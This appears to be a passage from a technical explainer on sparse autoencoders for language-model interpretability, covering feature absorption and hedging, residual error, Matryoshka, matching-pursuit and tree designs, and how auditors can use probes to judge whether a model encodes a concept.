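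A second SAE trained on the residual also reproduces the first one's errors. In the one-feature dictionary whose "dog" feature tilts towards "labrador", the residual on a labrador is (−0.17, 0.72), which is perpendicular to the tilted feature. A new feature trained on this residual would therefore represent "labrador" minus about a quarter as much "dog". But absorption leaves nothing for a second SAE to correct, because it doesn't worsen the reconstruction.

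### What the residual does to the model's output

Researchers test how much a residual matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction partway through the network and measuring how the predictions change. Engels and colleagues did this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect from the linear error. The nonlinear error therefore matters to the output. It may carry information that the network uses, or adding it back may only cancel a disturbance that the SAE introduced.

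In 2024, Gurnee reported that SAE residuals were "pathological" because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random error of the same length did. This would mean that squared error understates how much an SAE loses.

The result depends on what counts as a random error. A direction chosen uniformly at random mostly points where real activations hardly differ. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used a more realistic baseline, and the residuals' effect no longer stood out. Heimersheim had already tried to fix the problem with an earlier baseline, but Lee (2024) considers it flawed because its directions involved subtracting the original activation.

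Removing an SAE's residual thus seems to do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size, but that damage can still be serious. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues traced how a model's behaviour depends on SAE features, using a graph that also included the residuals as nodes. Removing the residuals disrupted the model severely for residual-stream SAEs and less for attention and feed-forward SAEs.

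The size of a residual is also a poor guide to which behaviour it affects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in another study that Shi and colleagues review, looked for directions that strongly influence which words a model produces. They split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of 16 such directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. They didn't test whether SAEs miss the small part, but an SAE could miss it and still explain over 90% of the variance of such vectors.

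Large components can be unimportant too. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had almost no effect on the output at positions after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 features to represent it.

### Three quantities called "dark matter"

Researchers often call what an SAE fails to explain its "dark matter", but they measure it in different ways. Shi and colleagues sort the published figures into three kinds, restated here as the share left out:

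| What the share refers to | Model and method | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs of three widths | At most 35% |
| Variance of the activations | Gemma 2 9B, unlimited width (extrapolated) | 19% |
| Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | 18-layer model, one transcoder per layer | 63% |
| Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | The same model, cross-layer transcoder | 39% |
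| Prompts without a satisfying explanation, in the researchers' judgment | Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer transcoder | About 75% |

(A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reproduces what a layer computes instead of the layer's own activation. A cross-layer transcoder does this for several layers at once.)

These percentages have different denominators, so we can't compare them. A path counts as unexplained if it passes through even one residual, so longer paths are more likely to be unexplained. The average path has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If every path had the average length, the 37% of per-layer paths that avoid all residuals would imply a 76% chance of avoiding one at each step. With the same chance per step, 54% of cross-layer paths would avoid all residuals, compared with the measured 61%. Shorter paths could therefore account for most of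 the drop in unexplained paths from 63% to 39%, and better reconstruction at each step for only a small part.

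## Can other SAE designs keep both the general and the specific concept?

A second SAE trained on the residual can't undo absorption, so researchers who want to keep the general and the specific concept have changed the encoder, the training objective or both.

### What an encoder can detect

Hindupur and colleagues compare SAE encoders by the region of activation space in which a feature fires. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, this region is one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can detect a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. With a TopK encoder, a feature fires only if it is among the k largest, so its region also depends on the other features. This suits concepts that lie at different angles. But every input gets the same number of active features, so TopK works best if all concepts need the same number of directions.

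They tested these predictions on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Some clusters were near the origin and others further out. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

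Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. With k = 32, TopK would leave more than a fifth of the variance of the last two clusters in the residual.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to an input's distance from a learned point. Its activations always sum to 1, so one feature's activation can rise only if others fall. SpaDE's best features had an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, but the experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another. If one feature's point is on labradors, at (1, 1), and another's is on other breeds, at (1, 0), then unless SpaDE's scale parameter is small, only the nearer feature fires, and again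 no feature represents all dogs.

A standard ReLU encoder can compute a "dog" feature that fires on all dogs or one that fires only on dogs that aren't labradors, because a single flat boundary can separate either group from everything else. The training objective determines which version the encoder learns.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the objective. They put the features in a fixed order and choose several cut-offs, the last of which is the full width of the dictionary. Training then minimises

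the sum, over all cut-offs m, of ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m features)‖²

along with a sparsity penalty at each level or an encoder that limits the number of active features. The features before the first cut-off form a narrow dictionary that has to reconstruct every input without help from the rest. Each later cut-off adds more features to the same dictionary, like the nested Russian dolls that give the design its name.

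Suppose the inner dictionary contains only "dog" and the full one has a second feature. With λ = 0.1 at both levels and a zero bias, the loss on a labrador is:

| Second feature | Inner dictionary | Full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Labrador", and "dog" fires too | 1.19 | 0.38 | 1.57 |
| "Labrador that is a dog", and "dog" is silent | 2.00 | 0.27 | 2.27 |

The merged feature still lowers the loss in the full dictionary by 0.11. But the SAE computes each activation once and uses it at every level, so if the "dog" feature doesn't fire on labradors, the inner dictionary has no reconstruction for them at all, which adds 0.81 to the loss.

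In the dictionary with the lowest loss, the "labrador" feature still absorbs a little of "dog", but no longer all of it. If the direction of the "dog" feature stays fixed, that feature's activation is 0.82 on a labrador and 0.90 on other breeds.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The innermost dictionary had 2,048 features, and there were five levels in all. They compared these with BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. At an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

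| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE leaves 30% of the variance in its residual instead of 28%. With more active features, the language model's prediction loss was about the same with either reconstruction in place of the activation. The Matryoshka SAE took around 50% longer to train.

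The nested dictionaries also reduced the merging of other concepts. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the feature directions of both designs, using dictionaries of 36,864 features. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions, so the Matryoshka features shared fewer parts.

They give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had gained a feature of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had a general one that fired on both.

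This protection depends on where the features fall in the order. If "dog" and "labrador" are both among the first 2,048 features, every level contains both of them, and merging them lowers the loss at every level. Using more levels makes this less likely. A version with ten levels had slightly less absorption than one with five, but its reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions much more and its features were harder to interpret.

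The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs also don't seem to represent more concepts. Bussmann and colleagues compared the features of SAEs trained on a chess-playing model with a predefined list of board properties. Matryoshka SAEs covered the properties about as well as other designs when few features were active, and somewhat less well when more than about 150 were. Although they led on SynthSAEBench, where most concepts belong to hierarchies, they fell far below TopK in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, where all concepts were independent.

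### The trade-off between absorption and hedging

The inner dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE is narrow, and in a narrow dictionary the direction for "dog" tilts towards the direction for "labrador". Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

The dog example shows how large the effect could be. Let β be the weight of the inner dictionary's loss relative to that of the full dictionary, and let the penalty be negligible. On other breeds, a tilt of θ adds an error of sin²θ at both levels, because the "labrador" feature can't subtract the unwanted part. On labradors, the tilt reduces the inner error, and the full dictionary reconstructs the input exactly either way. The average loss over dog inputs is

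0.8(1 + β) sin²θ + 0.2β(1 − sin 2θ)

which is smallest where tan 2θ = 0.5β/(1 + β). The table sets this tilt beside the amount of absorption. The absorption column uses λ = 0.1 and keeps "dog" pointing in its true direction. Without absorption, the activation would be 0.90.

| Weight β of the inner dictionary | Tilt towards "labrador" | Activation of "dog" on a labrador |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0° | 0 |
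| 0.25 | 2.9° | 0.64 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka) | 7.0° | 0.82 |
| Inner loss alone shapes "dog" | 13.3° | 0.90 |

Weighting the inner loss more heavily keeps "dog" active on labradors but tilts its direction away from the true "dog" direction. In this example, the tilt in a standard Matryoshka SAE is about half that in a dictionary with a single feature, because the full dictionary's loss partly corrects it.

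Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting the weight at each level, in a design called a balance Matryoshka SAE. Hedging makes the encoder for "dog" respond more strongly when the dog is a labrador, and absorption makes it respond less strongly, so the right weight could make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of β = 0.25 gave nearly perfect features. But they started training from the correct solution, so the result only shows that training stays near it, and training from another starting point might not reach it.

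The cancellation applies only to the encoder. Absorption doesn't change the direction of the parent's feature, so that direction stays tilted. A balanced "dog" feature could detect dogs accurately and still add some "labrador" when researchers steer a model with its direction.

One weight can't balance children of different frequencies either. When the three children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent's feature still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child still absorbed it slightly. This may be because, in the formulas for the dog example, the tilt from hedging grows with the share of dogs that are labradors, but the amount by which absorption lowers "dog" on each labrador doesn't depend on that share. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each feature, which they leave to future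 work.

They also trained balanced SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, with 32,768 features in five levels, the smallest of which had 128. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost dictionary 32% of the weight of the full one, did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures:

- how well single features detect labelled concepts;
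- how few features a first letter is split across;
- how selectively removing a concept's features harms a classifier for that concept.

Absorption stayed low. Higher multiples did better on a fourth measure, which tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from using a misleading cue such as gender. Chanin and colleagues expected this measure to agree with the third and can't explain why it didn't.

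None of these benchmarks measures hedging. Chanin and colleagues measured it in ordinary SAEs of different widths and inferred that the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE behave like the narrow ones. An experiment by Bussmann and colleagues gives this inference some indirect support. They trained a Matryoshka SAE in which the larger dictionaries did not influence the features of the smaller ones (the last row of the table). When few features were active, absorption fell further, but single features became worse at detecting concepts and at removing misleading cues. More hedging would have these effects, but other causes are possible.

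### Choosing features one at a time

Matching-pursuit SAEs change the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapt an older sparse-coding algorithm that works as follows:

1. Start with the whole activation, minus the bias, as the unexplained part.
2. Measure the unexplained part along every feature's direction and choose the feature with the largest value.
3. Give that feature an activation equal to this value, and subtract its contribution from the unexplained part.
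4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

On an input about a wolf, the encoder selects "wolf" and subtracts it. What remains, the residual, contains nothing that would activate "dog", so the method avoids the false "dog" activation that a simple one-pass encoder produced in the earlier example.

When the input is a labrador, a dictionary with separate "dog" and "labrador" features fires both at full strength. The encoder subtracts "dog" from (1, 1), then finds "labrador" in the remaining (0, 1). What remains after each step is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the method favours children whose directions are perpendicular to their parent's. Siblings such as "labrador" and "poodle" can still overlap if the network represents them that way.

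Costa and colleagues tested several SAE designs on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into the children. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but made siblings point partly away from each other. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and the sibling relationships, as long as the siblings were at most moderately similar. It recovered both less well as siblings became more similar. When they were most similar, it kept parents and children apart but misrepresented how similar the siblings were.

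However, choosing features one at a time doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains "dog" and "labrador that is a dog", the merged feature scores 1.41 on a labrador and "dog" scores 1. The encoder chooses the merged feature, which leaves no residual, so "dog" doesn't fire. Separate "dog" and "labrador" features would need two steps to reconstruct the same activation. In a small synthetic tree, there may be enough steps for every concept present, so saving one helps little. A language model's activation probably contains more concepts than the encoder has steps, so the encoder can use each saved step to represent another concept.

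This may explain why the method had the worst absorption of the four designs when Cao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small. It had the best reconstruction, but its features were harder to interpret, and more so as the number of active features grew. On four vision models, Costa and colleagues also found that it explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features.

Costa and colleagues suggest, on what they call indirect evidence, that the better reconstruction may come from concepts that no single linear measurement can detect. Such concepts could make up part of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found. When Engels and colleagues used a similar greedy encoder with existing dictionaries, the nonlinear error hardly changed, so any gain would have to come from training the dictionary and the encoder together.

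The number of steps can also vary without retraining, and adding a step never increases the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE, by contrast, can get worse when k differs from its training value. Costa and colleagues built their design to find hierarchical concepts. They don't claim that it is better overall, and they warn that it may work poorly for concepts arranged in other ways.

### A tree of features

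Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE divides its features into layers and assigns each one a parent in a lower layer, or no parent. The encoder sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the squared error after each layer, so the parents have to reconstruct the input before the children refine the reconstruction.

A fixed tree would leave many features stuck under parents that rarely fire, so Cao and colleagues periodically rearrange the tree during training. They move features that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated loss per child. In one four-layer SAE, this reduced the share of dead features in the third layer from 8% to almost none. They still report more dead features than in other designs.

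If "labrador" is a child of "dog", it can fire only when "dog" does, so it can't suppress "dog" completely. But the tree protects only the assigned parent, so if "labrador" has no parent, or has "pet" as its parent, its direction can still absorb "dog".

Two features can fire together without being related, as the example of time and politics showed. Cao and colleagues therefore add a test, the reconstruction condition, which compares both features' directions with a probe for the child's concept. A pair's score is the lower of the two alignments, so both features have to contribute to the concept.

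They argue that the layered loss encourages this. With an ordinary loss, the child can reconstruct the concept alone while the parent contributes nothing. The layered loss penalises that solution because the first layer contains only the parent. Their analysis also allows the parent to learn the child's concept while the child contributes nothing. A "dog" feature that turned into a "labrador" feature would be an extreme case of hedging, which Cao and colleagues did not measure.

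The condition can also reject a correct pair. In the dog example, the probe with the widest margin between labradors and all other inputs points exactly along "labrador", since only that direction separates labradors from other dogs. "Dog" is perpendicular to it, so it would score zero even though it is the right parent. The condition works better if the probe's direction also includes some of what labradors share with other dogs.

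Cao and colleagues compared the designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features each:

| Design | Absorption and splitting | Similarity between feature directions | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Better than TopK | Lowest | Worse than Tree SAE |
| Tree SAE | Better than TopK | Slightly higher than Matryoshka | Better than TopK and Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | Worse than TopK | Higher than TopK | Best |

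With about 6,000 features, the Tree SAE also had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAE. With 49,000, the two were about equal.

The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than TopK, which is surprising because we would normally expect rules about which features may fire together to make reconstruction worse. One possible reason is that the tree also makes the encoder more flexible. A child fires only where both its own condition and its parent's hold, so the region where it fires can have several boundaries.

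Cao and colleagues also found far more parent-child pairs that met both of their conditions in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. This is weaker evidence of a better hierarchy, because they built the Tree SAE to meet these conditions. A more neutral result is that children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so siblings mostly covered different cases. Some pairs in the tree still failed the reconstruction condition.

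### What happens to the optimality conditions

Dorrell derives his conditions for SAEs trained to minimise one reconstruction error plus a penalty on summed activation. All of these designs change that objective, so his results don't carry over directly. His condition on pairs of features rules out a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does. A Matryoshka SAE can keep such a pair if the two features belong to different levels, and a Tree SAE requires "labrador" to fire only when "dog" does if "dog" is its parent.

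The covariance relation also changes in a Matryoshka SAE, because a feature in the innermost dictionary affects the error at every level. With equal weights, if tilting the feature can't lower the loss, then the sum of mean[zⱼe] over all levels must be a multiple of the feature's direction. The full dictionary's residual no longer has to meet this condition on its own. With the 7-degree tilt in the dog example, that residual contains −0.12 of "labrador" on a poodle, even though "labrador" has a feature.

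A matching-pursuit SAE has no penalty on activation size, so it doesn't shrink activations by λ. The tilt argument also needs revising, because it holds the activations fixed. Here the encoder chooses features by measuring along the dictionary's own directions, so tilting "dog" changes when and how strongly that feature fires.

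## Does a missing feature mean that the network lacks the concept?

A missing feature doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, because SAEs don't have a feature for every concept a network encodes. If an auditor checking what a language model represents searches an SAE's dictionary for "labrador" and finds no such feature, the model may still encode "labrador".

### From a missing feature to a missing concept

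Each of the possible fates of a concept can mislead the auditor in its own way:

- If the concept has its own feature, the auditor may still overlook it, because searches usually rely on machine-written descriptions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".
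- If "dog" is split, the auditor finds labradors and poodles but no general "dog" feature.
- If "dog" is absorbed, the auditor finds a "dog" feature that ignores labradors, and may conclude that the network doesn't treat labradors as dogs.
- If "labrador" is hedged, part of it is in the direction of a feature labelled "dog".
- If "labrador" is in the residual, no search of the dictionary will find it.

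Dorrell gives a real example of the second mistake. In a study by Anthropic, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split in a wider SAE into features for its digits, its letters and its encoded ASCII text. Dictionary learning splits a strict hierarchy even if the network encodes it, so this split is very weak evidence that networks don't encode hierarchies.

A missing feature is stronger evidence that the network lacks a concept when the SAE finds a larger share of the network's concepts. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the network encodes the concept, and the SAE never learns a feature for a concept the network lacks. If the SAE has features for 90% of the network's concepts, not finding one lowers the probability to 9%. If the share is 43%, as for TopK in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the probability falls only to 36%. At 8%, typical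 of the other designs in that test, it falls to 48%. No one knows the share for a real language model, and it will be lower for rare concepts.

A feature can also be missing by chance. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained four SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. The network they studied works out the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. A feature for events dominated by lower-quality signals passed all their validation tests in only one of the four SAEs, although the others had similar features. For language models, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that SAEs with different random starts share only 30% of their features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that we should expect such differences if a concept lies along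 a curve, because many sets of features can cover the same curve equally well.

### From a silent feature to an absent concept

The auditor might instead have a "dog" feature and see that it doesn't fire on some text. With absorption, this is reasonable evidence on average that the text contains no dog, but it doesn't help rule out labradors. With the frequencies used earlier (dogs in a quarter of inputs, labradors in 5%), the feature is silent on 80% of inputs. Only 6% of these contain a dog, compared with 25% of all inputs, but all the dogs the feature misses are labradors.

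There are other reasons why no feature may fire for a concept that is present. The concept may be weaker than the sparsity penalty λ, other features may have filled all the slots of a TopK encoder, or a one-pass encoder may have made a mistake. If a concept is present in most inputs, the dictionary may contain only a feature for its absence, which doesn't fire exactly when the concept is present.

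The feature may also be narrower than its label. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 on English texts. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire at all on the French phrase for "living room". An auditor who trusted the label would have concluded that the French texts didn't mention living rooms.

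*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't depend on labels. It checks whether a feature also fires on new texts that people can't tell apart from the ones that activate it. The test can reveal a feature that fires unreliably, but it would probably miss both problems above. The texts that activate an absorbed "dog" feature contain no labradors, so new texts that resemble them won't contain any either. Texts that resemble English mentions of living rooms will also be in English.

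### Probing the activation, the reconstruction, the features and the residual

A better check is for the auditor to train a linear probe directly on labelled activations, as in the first-letter tests. The probe has a direction u, and its score for an activation x is u·x. If the probe can detect the concept in new texts, the activations contain information about it, whether or not the dictionary has a feature for it.

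The same probe can show where the SAE puts that information. Since the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the residual e,

u·x = u·(Wz + b) + u·e

The auditor can also train a probe on the feature activations z, starting with the best single feature and adding more. The table shows what each pattern of results suggests.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Features | Residual | Explanation it supports |
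|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | One is enough | Faint trace | The concept has its own feature |
| Works | Works | Several are needed | Faint trace | The concept is split, absorbed or spread over several features |
| Works | Fails or nearly fails | None works well | Strong signal | The dictionary lacks the concept, or the encoder doesn't activate its feature |
| Works | Works partly | Work partly | Works partly | The dictionary covers only some cases, or the encoder makes erratic mistakes |
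| Fails | Fails | Several together work | Fails | The activation encodes the concept nonlinearly |
| Fails | Fails | Fail | Fails | The concept is absent here, or these probes can't read it |

The dictionary with a "dog" feature and a merged feature for "labrador that is a dog" shows the pattern for absorption. With λ = 0.1 and zero bias, its reconstruction contains 0.93 of "dog" on a labrador and 0.90 on other breeds, so a probe along "dog" finds every dog. The "dog" feature alone misses the labradors, but adding the merged feature recovers them.

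In the dictionary whose only feature is the "dog" direction tilted towards "labrador", 95% of the difference between a labrador and another dog along the "labrador" direction stays in the residual. A signal that strong in the residual shows that the dictionary has no working feature for "labrador".

The strength of the signal matters as well as the probe's accuracy. When "dog" has its own feature, shrinkage still leaves 0.1 of "dog" in the residual. Without noise, a new probe trained on the residual could detect dogs perfectly, because AUC doesn't depend on scale. The auditor should therefore apply the original direction u to both the reconstruction and the residual, and compare how much of "dog" each contains.

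A strong signal in the residual can mean either that the dictionary has no direction for the concept or that it has one the encoder didn't use. To find out which, the auditor can keep the dictionary fixed and solve for the best activations on each input. If the signal then moves into the reconstruction, the dictionary could represent the concept, but the encoder didn't produce the right activations.

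When an encoder makes erratic mistakes, such as sometimes activating its "dog" feature on wolves, the reconstruction and the residual contain opposite errors. These errors cancel when the two parts are added to give the original activation, so a probe can work on the activation but do worse on either part alone.

A linear probe can also detect some concepts from the features that it can't detect from the activation. Suppose one direction in the activation tracks a word's position in a passage, and two features measure the word's distance from the middle, one toward the start and the other toward the end. A linear probe on the activation can't detect "near either end", because both high and low values count. A linear probe on the features can, because the sum of their activations measures distance from the middle in either direction.

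If every probe fails, the concept may still be elsewhere in the network. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no validated feature for detector depth in the last layer of their network, but an SAE on the second layer had one with an AUC of 0.986.

### What a probe can't settle

A probe needs labelled examples, so the auditor must already have thought of the concept. The labels may also correlate with something else, which the probe can learn instead. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, AI-written text was more likely to end with a full stop and human text with a space, so a probe could tell them apart without learning anything about style. Similarly, a "labrador" probe trained on adverts from dog breeders might detect adverts rather than labradors. When validating features, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues guarded against this problem by comparing events that were similar in five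 other respects, such as brightness.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network has a single "labrador" direction either. The probe may classify labradors well by combining "dog", "yellow coat" and "fetches things", even if the network never represents "labrador" as a single concept.

It also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that removing a feature for bright, clean events changed the error in the network's predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features that fired equally often. But when they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how large the error would be, that output did depend on the feature. Whether a network "uses" a concept depends on which output we test, and we can only find out by intervening.

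In the same study, a linear probe on the last layer predicted large direction errors with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the study's tests for predicting them. Linear probes also recovered measures of whether an event's light was elongated or compact, and no single feature matched these either. The SAE explained 99.4% of the variance, so the information is probably spread over several features, although it could also be in the remaining 0.6%.

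### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features matched the network's concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled than a probe on the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

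For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used the network's activation directly, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's available methods improved the final test score. For each task, they chose the method that did best on separate validation data, because comparing many SAE probes on the test data would have favoured probes that scored well by chance. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

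The researchers expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, so they tested them with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and up to half the training labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

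An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs. It took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. They tried this approach on 60 of their tasks:

| SAE probe | Competing methods | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
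| Better of the two | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared when the competing method could also read the whole text. The same researchers' later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

These results are better evidence of how useful SAE features are than of which concepts are missing. An SAE probe limited to 128 features can lose because the rest of the information is in other features rather than in the residual. Wider dictionaries made little difference to the probes, which suggests that a shortage of features wasn't the main reason the SAEs failed on these tasks.

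### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a single task in more depth, and also probed the reconstruction. The task was to detect whether a user was asking the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 for something harmful. They trained their probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts used new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and others looked harmful but weren't.

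A linear probe on the activation was nearly perfect even on new kinds of prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Combining about 20 features worked almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly less well on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap with the linear probe.

A probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the activation for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The reconstruction therefore contains enough information to recognise the kinds of harmful prompts in the training data, but it lacks some information that helps with unfamiliar ones.

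Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the network's concepts, that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all, or that its features may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. The lower score of the probe on the reconstruction suggests that part of the problem is in the SAE, because that probe can draw on every feature and so can't be failing from using too few. Measuring the original probe's signal in the residual would help show whether the SAE left out a strong part of the concept or made many small errors.

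Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority, but they still found SAEs useful for checking data. For example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before the comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe.

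### Results that favour SAEs

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE features beat probes on activations in several safety-related tasks. They combined features across all tokens and used the whole dictionary, but their baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that this result need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, since the two studies also differ in their features and classifiers. The better baseline in Kantamneni and colleagues' test shows that the choice of baseline matters, but not that it explains the whole disagreement.

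Features can also have an advantage when labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical sentences and compared it with a standard dataset of grammatical judgments. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. The SAE had learned the feature without labels, so the labelling errors hadn't affected it. However, the logistic regression could also help identify the mislabelled sentences.

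Results on vision models suggest that an SAE's full set of features can retain a lot of information, even when single features are unreliable. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes to sort images into 100 classes, using either a model's activations or all of an SAE's features. For the model BLIP, accuracy was above 90% in every case.

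*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the negative results concern known concepts, for which one can train a probe or ask a language model, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts no one had thought to look for. For example, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers would engage with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

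In another case, researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. Intervention experiments supported this. A probe could also have detected "rabbit", but only if someone had thought to train one for that word at that point in the text.

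Missing and unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it and test the hypothesis directly. However, they can't draw conclusions about concepts that no feature suggested. An SAE may reveal that a model is tracking something unexpected, but finding nothing unexpected in an audit is much weaker evidence that the model isn't.

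### What an auditor may claim

If an SAE has a "labrador" feature that passes a test on labelled text, the auditor may claim that the SAE found a usable detector for labradors, with the precision and recall measured on that kind of text. Good benchmark scores don't show that the feature matches a concept in the network, because the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built scored close to ordinary ones on sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). To claim that the network uses the concept, the auditor needs to show that intervening on the feature has a larger effect than intervening on suitable control features.

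An auditor who finds no "labrador" feature can claim only that one search of one dictionary, at one layer, didn't find it. A successful probe on the activation shows that the information is there despite the missing feature. If the probe fails, the auditor can add that a linear probe couldn't detect "labrador" at that layer with the available examples, which is still a weaker claim than that the network lacks the concept.

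If a "dog" feature doesn't activate on a text, an auditor can claim that the text probably isn't about a dog only if the feature has high recall on similar texts. This feature has no recall on texts about labradors, which an auditor can discover by testing each breed. Some concepts, such as deception, have no complete list of cases to test, so the auditor can make the claim only about the kinds of deception tested.
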